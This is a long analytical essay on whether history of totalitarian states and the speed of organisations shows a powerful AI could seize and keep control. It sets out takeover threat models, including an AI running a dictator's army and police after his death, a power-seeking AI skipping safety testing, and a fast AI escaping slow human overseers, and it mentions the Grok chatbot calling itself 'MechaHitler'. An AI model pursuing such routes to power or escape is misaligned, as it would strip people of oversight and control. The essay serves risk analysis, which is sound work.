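Hannah Arendt, whose *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) did much to establish the concept, thought totalitarian governments were distinguished by their use of terror. An ordinary tyrant frightens his opponents and stops when they give in. Under Hitler and Stalin, the terror grew after organised opposition had collapsed, because its purpose was to stop people acting on their own initiative at all. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave a more practical definition in 1956, based on six features: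 an official ideology that covers all of life, a single mass party usually led by one man, a police force that uses terror, and near-monopolies of mass communication, weapons and economic decisions.

In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that these features occur together because they all follow from the aim of remaking human nature. People do not want to change, so the government has to threaten them, and it makes the threats credible by carrying them out on a huge scale. It needs to control the press to spread its ideology and suppress competing ones. It needs to control the economy to pay for all this, to prevent rival centres of power and to make everyone depend on the state for a living.

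Many historians think no state has ever fitted the definition of totalitarianism. Nazi ministries and party offices fought one another constantly, and Soviet citizens stole from their workplaces and traded on the black market. Control was never total, but a state can fall short of that and still come much closer to it than any company has.

### How the control worked

The Soviet Union under Stalin controlled people mainly by deciding where they could live and work, and by killing and imprisoning vast numbers of them. From 1932 city dwellers needed internal passports, which most collective farmers did not get until the 1970s. In January 1933, during a famine that killed millions, the government stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban to look for food. From 1940 it was a crime to leave a job without permission.

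In July 1937 the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, gave every region quotas of people to shoot and people to imprison. Regional police chiefs asked Moscow for larger quotas. The NKVD's own records for 1937 and 1938 show about 1.6 million arrests and 681,692 death sentences. The death sentences averaged more than 900 a day, and their total equaled about one in 240 Soviet citizens. Historians disagree about how many deaths the records leave out.

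East Germany killed far fewer people but watched its population more closely. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. The Gestapo at its largest had about one for every 2,600 Germans. The Stasi's unofficial informers are usually estimated at 189,000, or one person in 87. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk thinks there were closer to 110,000, still about one in 150. In the 1970s the Stasi turned to methods that avoided imprisoning people, since Western newspapers could write about prisoners. Its officers spread rumours about dissidents, arranged for them to fail at work and set their friends against one another, often without the dissidents knowing who was responsible.

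The North Korean government sorts families into loyal, wavering and hostile classes according to what their ancestors did around the time of the Korean War, and a person's class affects their schooling, job and home. Neighbourhood units of a few dozen households report on their members. People need permits to travel between provinces, and legal radios receive only state stations. For decades most people got their food from the state. In 2014 a United Nations commission estimated that political prison camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people, or roughly one in every 200 to 300 North Koreans.

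Caplan estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. Some historians dispute these totals, partly because they include deaths from famine. Caplan argues that only a small fraction of the brutality was needed to keep power. He points out that after Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Once people know what a government is willing to do, it can control them with fairly little force.

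### What frightened people do not report

Governments that rule by fear have trouble finding out what is going on. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him about their discontent, so as he becomes more powerful he knows less about who might overthrow him.

On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that his officials had gathered in Bucharest. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968. Film of the 1989 speech shows his surprise when the crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

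Repression also gives a dictator the means to crush a revolt, so it does not necessarily make him less safe. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, built a model to compare the two effects. In the model, nobody knows whether the ruler is popular. The public always shows support if he is, and the more repressive the regime, the more likely it is to show support even if he isn't. The ruler then decides whether to call out his security forces, which always works but costs him something, though less in a more repressive regime because the forces are already on the payroll. If he doesn't, the opposition can challenge him, and it succeeds if he is unpopular.

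Suppose, for example, that there is a 40% chance that the ruler is popular, and that the opposition will rise only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular. If an unpopular ruler still gets cheers half the time, the chance that a cheered ruler is popular is, by Bayes' rule, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%.

| Chance that the public cheers an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | What the opposition does if the forces stay in barracks |
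|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | Nothing |
| 50% | 57% | Rises |
| 90% | 43% | Rises |

In the mildest regime the ruler faces no dilemma, because everybody believes the cheers. In the other two, he has to choose between ordering a crackdown he may not need and gambling that the cheers are sincere. Suppose that staying in power without a crackdown is worth 1 to him, and that staying in power with one is worth 0.4 in the middle regime and 0.8 in the harshest. The gamble is worth 0.57 in the middle regime and 0.43 in the harshest, because those are his chances of surviving it. So the ruler of the middle regime gambles and loses power 43% of the time, while the ruler of the harshest regime always orders a crackdown and never falls.

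According to this model, a dictator is in danger when he has frightened people enough that their cheers no longer show real support, but not enough to make repression easy. Gehlbach and colleagues add that he can improve his position by holding elections that he partly controls. If he wins, the opposition cannot tell whether he is popular or cheated, and it will not protest if he cheated only moderately.

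The model assumes that security forces obey, but they do not always do so. In Romania, the army changed sides the day after Ceauşescu's speech. The secret police can also be well informed and still miss the main threat. In June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 activists in East Germany, but the greater danger came that autumn from the hundreds of thousands of people who had not joined one.

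Fear also distorts information about other matters. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and collectivise its farms within a few years. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state based its share on the false reports, so villages handed over grain they needed to eat, and China exported millions of tonnes while people starved. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the problems in a private letter to Mao in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people who agreed with Peng. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million, and Caplan uses 30 million.

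Caplan also cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, and Hitler, who made his own defeat certain by declaring war on the United States. He blames both mistakes on the concentration of power and on subordinates who were afraid to bring bad news, because warning of a disaster sounded too much like dissent. But he cautions that totalitarian methods can work well when brute force is enough. Stalin made nuclear weapons the top priority of the whole Soviet economy and had a bomb by 1949.

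These errors mostly harmed people other than those who made them. Mao kept power until he died, seventeen years after he dismissed Peng. The dictator's dilemma made these governments stupid and dangerous, but it weakened their control over their own people much less than one might expect.

### The people around the ruler

A dictator usually has more to fear from his colleagues than from the public. The political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders who held office between 1946 and 2008, and found 303 who lost power by unconstitutional means and whose manner of removal was clear.

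| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders, usually in a coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The median leader in Svolik's data lasted about three and a half years. Such leaders cannot rule without generals, ministers and police chiefs, who together can remove them. But few of these leaders were totalitarian, and Svolik distinguishes rulers whose allies can still threaten them from those who have gained so much power that a coup is no longer realistic.

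Stalin gained his control by killing his allies. By Nikita Khrushchev's count, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people elected to the Central Committee at the 1934 party congress. Stalin's purges also killed three of the army's five marshals a few years before the war with Germany.

A theoretical paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, treats this sort of damage as part of a cycle. Repression makes a ruler safer for now but makes losing power more dangerous for him. So he picks subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, and they are less able to stop him from making terrible decisions. The paper applies the idea to Russia, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

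Dependence on insiders limits dictators, but a determined dictator can escape most of that dependence if he accepts worse advice. Neither Stalin nor Mao faced a serious internal threat in his last years, and no insider has removed a North Korean leader.

### Death and disillusion

No ruler so far has avoided dying. Stalin's successors kept the one-party state and the planned economy, but they killed far fewer people and released most labour camp prisoners. In 1956 Khrushchev told the party that Stalin had committed terrible crimes, which demoralised communists in the Soviet Union and abroad. His colleagues removed him peacefully in 1964 and stopped the public criticism, but they did not bring back mass killing. As the men who had made their careers under Stalin grew old, it became harder to find a reliable one to lead the country. In 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His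 moderate reforms got out of control, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved.

China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping had allowed peasants to farm for themselves and begun to open the economy. China remained a dictatorship but stopped trying to control every part of people's lives.

Caplan argues that these systems collapsed because the people at the top changed what they wanted, and not, as many people think, because the systems did not work. He says they were most secure when they were performing worst. Nobody threatened Stalin or Mao while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. The Soviet Union might have survived if the leadership had considered only hardliners for the top post in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng, who later led China's reforms, killed.

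If Caplan is right, the history also bears on premise 1, that states are agents with goals of their own. The goals that made the Soviet Union so murderous were largely Stalin's, and many ended when he died. One-party rule and central planning lasted nearly four more decades, so the state did have some goals that did not depend on one man, though they were much less dangerous.

### Neighbours

War ended two of the worst regimes. Allied armies ended Nazi rule in Germany after 12 years, and a Vietnamese invasion drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years. Neither government faced an internal opposition strong enough to remove it. Hitler might well have ruled for life had he followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted.

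Foreign countries also weakened totalitarian states just by being richer and freer. These governments restricted travel and censored the news, but senior officials went abroad and could see how other people lived. Caplan thinks this is probably the main reason new leaders stopped believing in their own system and moderated their policies.

A totalitarian regime lasts longest if each new leader is a true believer. A government can protect the faith of its officials, including its future leaders, by cutting the country off from the outside world. But it then loses foreign ideas and technology, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

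North Korea has survived the dilemma for longer than most people expected. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed, and has twice handed power from father to son. An heir has obvious reasons to preserve the system, and Kim Jong Un removed possible rivals. He had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in 2013, and South Korea's intelligence service blames North Korea for the killing of his half-brother at an airport in Malaysia in 2017. The country is extremely poor, and South Korea's central bank estimates its income per head at about a thirtieth of the South's. But its nuclear weapons make the regime very risky to remove, however far behind the country falls, and China, its neighbour, buys its goods and does not want it to collapse.

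Even in North Korea, control has slipped. The food distribution system broke down in the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and survivors began buying food in unofficial markets. Traders brought in South Korean films along with rice. In 2020 the government passed a law that allows the death penalty for distributing such films.

### What would make it last

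Caplan asked whether most totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. There are very few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as a single case because the countries fell together. But he thinks luck played a large part, and that two changes could make such regimes last far longer.

One would be a solution to the problem of succession. He argues that better surveillance alone would not be enough, because these governments were already very good at finding dissidents. The threat came from private sceptics who rose through the party, as Gorbachev did. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify such people, drugs might make everyone docile, and medicine that kept a dictator healthy indefinitely would remove the need for a successor.

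A totalitarian world government would have no richer neighbours to disillusion its officials or invade it, and it could stop developing new technology without falling behind anybody. Caplan thinks a handful of totalitarian states dividing up the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. Orwell suggested that such states would even help one another, since each could use the others as enemies to keep its people loyal. When Caplan described the chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader drew the hopeful conclusion from the same idea that a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for extraordinary powers.

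Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. He lowered it to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if the number falls to one. If every future without a single world state carried a 0.1% risk, his overall figure would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. He said his estimates were guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributes to the absence of other countries.

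In a footnote, Caplan discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a country might impose world government by force after a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI. He finds this highly implausible because modern communications would stop the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. The history of the atomic bomb supports his view, since the United States had it alone for only four years. But the Soviet Union needed those four years even with the help of spies, and a lead of that length might matter much more if the technology improved quickly.

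80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* gives AI a much larger role. The organisation, which advises people on careers that might reduce global risks, lists war, internal resistance and succession as the three things that have ended totalitarian regimes, and argues that AI could help a dictator with all of them. It suggests a solution to succession that Caplan did not consider, in which a dictator puts an AI in charge of the army and the police and tells it to pursue his goals after his death, with digital error correction to stop those goals from drifting. 80,000 Hours still puts the chance of stable totalitarianism in roughly the next century below 1%, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist and partly because such a dictator would have to solve hard technical problems and prevent many future social changes. It says it is very uncertain about every number in the calculation.

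### Surveillance with AI

Some of the technology is already in use. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app was linked to a system that collected data on everybody in the region and flagged people for officers to investigate. Reasons for suspicion included using an unusual amount of electricity and seldom talking to the neighbours.

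Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* (Noahpinion) that machine learning could give authoritarian governments far more control than twentieth-century dictators had. The best measurements of its effects so far come from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese police purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. The police bought more of the technology where there had been unrest, and afterwards there was less unrest than the economists would otherwise have expected.

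This is evidence that AI helps prevent protest, and it also bears on the dictator's dilemma. A government with cameras and phone records relies less on what frightened people choose to report. Those records would not have shown Mao's officials how much grain was in the fields, but satellite images might have. It is much less clear that AI could identify a future Gorbachev, which Caplan thinks matters most. He would have to have revealed his views in something he wrote or said, and ambitious officials in such countries have always avoided doing that.

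China's surveillance equipment did not prevent protests against Covid restrictions in many cities in November 2022. Police later traced some of the demonstrators through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

### What states do to the corporation argument

China had about 650 million people in 1958, more than a fifth of humanity. Mao's government could take their food, decide their work and forbid them to move, and they had no way to remove it. Collective agents such as this have come close, within their own borders, to the kind of control that people fear from AI. That control has usually ended because of a foreign army or because the leaders changed their minds.

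This weakens Grace's parallel, which works because few people expect corporations to destroy us. If we replace "corporation" with "state" in her argument, the prediction of disaster no longer looks silly. Powerful states have caused some of the worst disasters in history, and many sensible people think a nuclear war between them could kill billions. Someone who believes the usual case for AI risk can easily accept the comparison with states.

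Hanson's argument from the track record holds up better. Several states did try to conquer as much as they could, and their failure is better evidence than the restraint of companies that never tried. But two of the main reasons totalitarian rule ended were that rulers died and their successors stopped believing. An AI need not die, and nobody knows whether its goals would drift. Totalitarian governments also suffered from poor information, but an AI would have this problem only to the extent that it relied on reports from frightened people.

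Outside rivals are the other main reason totalitarian states' control has been limited. Every such state so far has had neighbours, which made it hard to expand and helped weaken it from within. These states' failure to conquer the world is good evidence that doing so is hard, but very poor evidence about how long a takeover would last, because a successful agent would have no neighbours left.

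## How fast organisations can think and decide

Opponents of a dangerous company or state have usually had time to respond. Parliament spent decades bringing the East India Company under control, and Britain began to rearm several years before Hitler invaded Poland. People might not have that time with an AI, because computers do most of the things they can do much faster than we can. This difference in speed makes premise 5 of the corporation argument, that AI would resemble organisations in the respects that matter, look weak. How weak depends on what kind of speed organisations lack and how much of gaining power consists of thinking.

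Engineers distinguish two kinds of speed. Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency is how long one item takes to pass through it. Robert Miles explains the difference with two ways of sending a large file. A dial-up internet connection delivers the first part almost at once but carries very little each second, while a disk sent by post takes days to arrive but delivers the whole file at once. If the disk holds a terabyte and arrives after two days, its average throughput is about 46 million bits a second. The dial-up line would need more than four years to send the same file.

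Miles thinks companies can put thousands of people on a large job and finish it far sooner than one person could, but a single question still has to wait for somebody to read it, think about it and answer. Arbital likewise notes that companies have no basic speed advantage over their own staff, because adding people does not make any of them think faster. In practice companies are usually slower than their staff, since most questions pass through several people. Miles believes this slowness is a large part of why companies are fairly easy to control, because even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

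### Steps that have to wait

Ten people can add up a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each. They cannot divide a simulation of a thousand seconds of weather in the same way, because whoever works on second 101 needs to know how second 100 ended. Most real jobs mix parallel work, like the addition, with serial work, like the simulation.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 how much the serial part matters. If a fraction *p* of a job can be shared among *N* workers and the rest has to be done in order, the job gets faster by a factor of

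speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, and 90 days of that work can be shared. A thousand workers would finish the shared part in about two hours, but the rest would still take ten days. The whole job would be done 9.9 times as fast, and adding more workers could never make it 10 times as fast.

| Share of the job that workers can divide | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
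|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Making each worker faster, unlike adding workers, also shortens the serial part. One worker who did everything 50 times as fast would finish the 100-day job in two days, well ahead of the thousand ordinary workers. A thousand of these faster workers would finish in about five hours.

Amdahl's law overstates how much organisations gain from adding people, because it leaves out the time people spend explaining things to each other. It also understates what organisations can do, because it assumes a job of fixed size. Companies mostly hire people to take on more work, and the law sets no limit on that. Boeing can increase its throughput by designing several aircraft at once, but it would struggle if a rival's surprise announcement on Monday required a new aircraft by Friday.

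### Ten thousand reports

How quickly an organisation can respond to a surprise depends partly on how quickly it can process information. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner worked out how long this processing takes, treating managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it used and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

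Suppose *N* reports arrive at the same moment and *P* managers have to reduce them to one summary, or pick the best of *N* proposals. In one step, a manager can read one report and combine it with what he has read so far. In the fastest arrangement, which Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out in detail, every manager first reads an equal share of the reports. The managers then pair up, and one of each pair hands his summary to the other, who combines the two. This halves the number of managers still working, and they repeat it until one is left. The total delay is

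*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

where log₂ *P* is the number of times *P* can be halved before reaching one. With 10,000 reports, and rounding the halvings up to whole steps, the delays are as follows.

| Managers | Steps spent reading reports | Steps spent combining summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 107 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The first hundred managers cut the delay by 99%. After that the gains shrink, and going from 5,000 managers to 10,000 saves no time, because the extra people add a round of combining summaries. The delay also depends on how the managers are arranged. If a hundred managers read a hundred reports each and all report to one boss, she has to read a hundred summaries after they finish, for a total of 200 steps.

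Each step also takes as long as a person needs to read and absorb a report. At ten minutes a step, one manager would need about 42 working weeks, a hundred managers a little over two working days, and 5,000 managers two and a half hours. A real company would take longer, because summaries sit in inboxes. If each of the 13 rounds of combining summaries waited for the next morning's meeting, the 5,000 managers would take more than two weeks. Copies of a program organised in the same way, taking five seconds a step, would finish in 75 seconds.

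In some related models, work arrives in a steady stream instead of a single batch. An organisation may then hire more managers to handle a faster flow as well as to finish each task sooner, as *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* explains. Hiring can therefore always increase an organisation's throughput, but it can reduce latency only up to a point.

In Schulte and Grüner's model, a group of managers can decide both faster and more accurately than one manager. Suppose there are 16 proposals, and a manager comparing two of them rejects the better one a tenth of the time. A manager working alone through the pile needs 16 steps and chooses the best proposal about 46% of the time, since a proposal near the top of the pile has to win up to 15 comparisons. Eight managers need five steps and choose the best about 66% of the time, because every proposal has to win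 only four. The model generously assumes that managers are equally good judges and that their mistakes are independent. Still, it suggests that when large organisations are slow, it is not because careful decisions require it.

### Human and machine working speeds

People are the slowest part of any such hierarchy. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of measurements of how fast people take in and act on information, and found that the rate is usually around 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

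Zheng and Meister's simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. A clear speaker, at 160 words a minute, reaches 13. People who memorise strings of binary digits in competitions manage about 5, and professional players of the computer game StarCraft about 10. The highest figures in their table are for reading, at 28 to 45, and recognising objects, at 30 to 50. Our senses collect about a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister do not know why we use so few of them.

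*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. For the same reason, the figure doesn't measure how good a thought is. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves conveys about five bits, whether she takes two seconds or twenty minutes. But the figure does show why better equipment has done so little to speed up organisations. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a brain implant might eventually be as fast as making a phone call. Email reaches the other side of the world in a second, but someone still has to read it.

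Large language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In 2026 the companies that sell access to these models commonly deliver 50 to 200 tokens a second, and some offer much more. In February OpenAI claimed more than 1,000 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller programming model that runs on specialised chips. The table converts these speeds to bits a second, using Zheng and Meister's figures of five characters a word and one bit a character.

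| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaker giving a talk | 160 | 13 |
| Model writing 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 375 |
| Model writing 1,000 tokens a second | 45,000 | 3,750 |

An ordinary model writes about 37 times as fast as a very good typist, and the fastest models write several hundred times as fast. The gap is larger for reading. A person reading 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word file, while a model can read it in well under a minute.

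These speeds exaggerate the advantage in some kinds of work. Models that reason step by step may write thousands of words before they answer, so they can take minutes over a question that an expert answers at once. A model writing software also has to wait while the software runs, and fast writing doesn't help if the thinking is poor. But chip makers and AI developers can make a model faster without making it less capable, while a company cannot hire an employee who is much faster than the rest. Fifty times human speed is therefore a reasonable assumption about what AI might do, and may be too low.

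### How long organisations take

Few researchers have carefully timed how organisations make decisions. Kathleen Eisenhardt did so in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), a study of eight American makers of small computers, then a fast-changing industry. She timed large decisions, such as whether to form an alliance or launch a new product line, from the first discussion to the commitment to act. The fast firms took between six weeks and four months, while the slow ones took at least six months and usually a year or more.

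The quick firms used more information than the slow ones and considered more options, often several at once. They also tended to perform better. So a company can decide several times as fast as its competitors without being careless, which agrees with Schulte and Grüner's model. Eight firms is a small sample, though, and even the quickest took six weeks to decide.

Governments can take much longer. American federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects, such as pipelines and highways, before approving them. The studies finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House office that oversees them. Most of that time goes on collecting data, consulting the public, revising drafts and waiting for other agencies, rather than on thinking about the project.

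In an emergency a government can skip most of this. American analysts identified Soviet missiles in photographs of Cuba on 15 October 1962, and President Kennedy heard about them the next morning. He and about a dozen advisers argued for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. They had cleared their diaries and were discussing whether to risk a nuclear war, so a few days is probably close to the fastest a government can make a hard decision well.

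Governments cannot keep up with faster events. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers told the American military at about 8:38 that hijackers had taken a passenger plane. Nine minutes later it hit the World Trade Center. The commission that investigated the attacks found that the military had even less warning of the other three hijackings. Permission to shoot down hijacked planes reached the air defence commanders at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last plane had crashed.

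### The vaccine that took two days and eleven months

If organisations spend most of their time waiting, a faster thinker might not gain much. Moderna's Covid vaccine is a well-known example. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the vaccine's design. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled.

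Amdahl's law also applies here, with thinking as the part that speeds up. Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days, so a machine that did it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. The two-day design also relied on years of earlier work by government scientists, who had learned how to hold the spike protein of related coronaviruses in a useful shape.

Manufacturing and trials took up most of the eleven months. The main trial began on 27 July with 30,000 volunteers. They needed two doses four weeks apart, and then the researchers had to wait for some of them to fall ill. The final analysis counted 196 cases of Covid, 185 of them in the placebo group. Moderna applied for authorisation on 30 November, and regulators granted it 18 days later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions reports that regulators' slow schedules delayed the vaccine, but an instant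 decision would have saved only about 5% of the eleven months.

The same paper predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, so its argument can hardly be that thinking never matters. It expects mathematics and computer science to speed up most, because researchers there can make progress by reasoning and simulation. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. It also predicts that human brains and institutional timetables will still limit good decision-making, even with very good AI advice.

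But the vaccine is weaker evidence for the importance of slow steps than it looks. The design that regulators authorised in December dated from January, so the trials showed that the vaccine worked and was safe but did not improve it. Without that evidence, giving it to hundreds of millions of people would have been reckless, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Someone able to tell in January that this one would succeed could have started vaccinating months earlier. Better judgement can replace some testing, although nobody knows how much.

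An AI that wanted power would also have less reason to be careful. A company tests a vaccine for months to avoid harming the people who take it. Someone making a weapon would still need to know that it works, but could skip the tests for whether it harms people.

### The dispute over speed limits

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be very large but just as gradual, even if its abilities advance quickly.

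Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the spread of AI into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is often the slowest because it requires people to agree. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they mention that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. They argue that an AI which improves its own design does not remove such limits, because they lie outside the AI.

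Their evidence comes mainly from work in which mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours, because it could play millions of games without hurting anybody.

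Field trials also reveal problems that no simulation would include. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic outsider's reading of the essay, describes a car park where Waymo's driverless taxis waited for customers. They crowded in at night and honked at one another for hours.

The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself to superhuman levels. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals have been slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok started calling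 itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people kept using it.

AI Futures also disputes the lesson from driverless cars. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It argues that driverless cars have taken twenty years to develop because current AI learns inefficiently from experience, and that a better learner would need far fewer trials. This is a good point about driving, although teenagers have already spent sixteen years watching how things move. It applies less well to vaccines, because volunteers in a trial still take weeks to fall ill, however well a machine learns.

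About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. AI Futures replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a politician's adviser could get a bad tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that people have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology of the kind, but that its effects do not show up in economy-wide figures. Diffusion may be slow, or this may be the early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity stalls while firms reorganise and then rises quickly. The disagreement over what comes later is harder to settle. Those who expect rapid change think that a sufficiently capable AI will solve the problems of its own deployment, which no earlier technology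 could do.

The two sides mostly discuss how soon AI will benefit or disrupt the economy, but a takeover raises a somewhat different question. Economic benefits depend on many organisations, including careful ones, whereas an AI seeking power could start with the careless ones. AI Futures names the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces as the three adopters that matter most in its scenario. None of these needs a regulator's approval the way a drug company does. Slow diffusion could even make an attack easier if electricity grids, hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly while attackers adopt it quickly.

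### Contests that speed decides

In computer attacks, a fast attacker can finish before the defender notices. On 25 January 2003 a tiny program called the Slammer worm began copying itself between computers, at first doubling in number every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had reached about 90% of the machines it could infect. It stole nothing, and engineers repaired most of the damage within days, so its speed did not bring anyone lasting power. It succeeded partly because many companies still had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

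Computers have done much of the trading in financial markets for years. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief gaps between the prices of two investments that track the same American shares. A typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, which is too short for a person to trade on. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing new software from seven servers, but that software was working properly, and removing it made the losses worse.

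Slow organisations can protect themselves by setting rules in advance that machines apply at machine speed. On 6 May 2010 the price of a widely traded American share-index future fell more than 5% in under five minutes, as automatic programs sold to one another. The Chicago exchange had a rule that stopped trading for five seconds when prices threatened to fall too far, and after it took effect, prices began to recover. Such rules work against dangers someone has foreseen, so they would be less reliable against an opponent that could study them.

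Minutes can matter in a military crisis. A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president might have ten minutes to decide how to respond to a warning. In a longer crisis, though, each side has to wait for the other. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and faster thinking in the White House would not have shortened the wait.

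Wars take longer, but delay can still decide them. In May 1940 the French army had about as many tanks as the Germans, and its commander, Maurice Gamelin, worked from a headquarters that had no radio. By some accounts his orders took two days to carry out, by which time the German tanks had moved. France surrendered within six weeks. The slow execution of orders was only one cause of the defeat, but it shows that a difference of a few days can matter when the opposing armies are similarly strong.

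A faster thinker would have less advantage in building factories, raising an army or winning over an electorate. The East India Company took about ninety years to conquer India, and quicker thinking in London would not have sped up its bullock carts. But slow communication weakened the directors' control over the company. Letters took around six months to reach Bengal from London, so the directors usually learned of a war after their employees had won or lost it. People who can act within days have often escaped the control of people who need a year to reply, and humans overseeing a much faster AI might be in the same position as the directors.

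A fast AI would also get more thinking done in a slow contest. Kasparov had a day for each move against the World, and a player who thought fifty times as fast would have had the equivalent of fifty days. Arbital uses the same reasoning about rival AI projects. If one project is two months ahead of another, and its system begins to think fifty times as fast as people do, the system can do more than eight years of thinking in those two months, though it still has only two months to build anything or run experiments.

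## Copying and self-improvement

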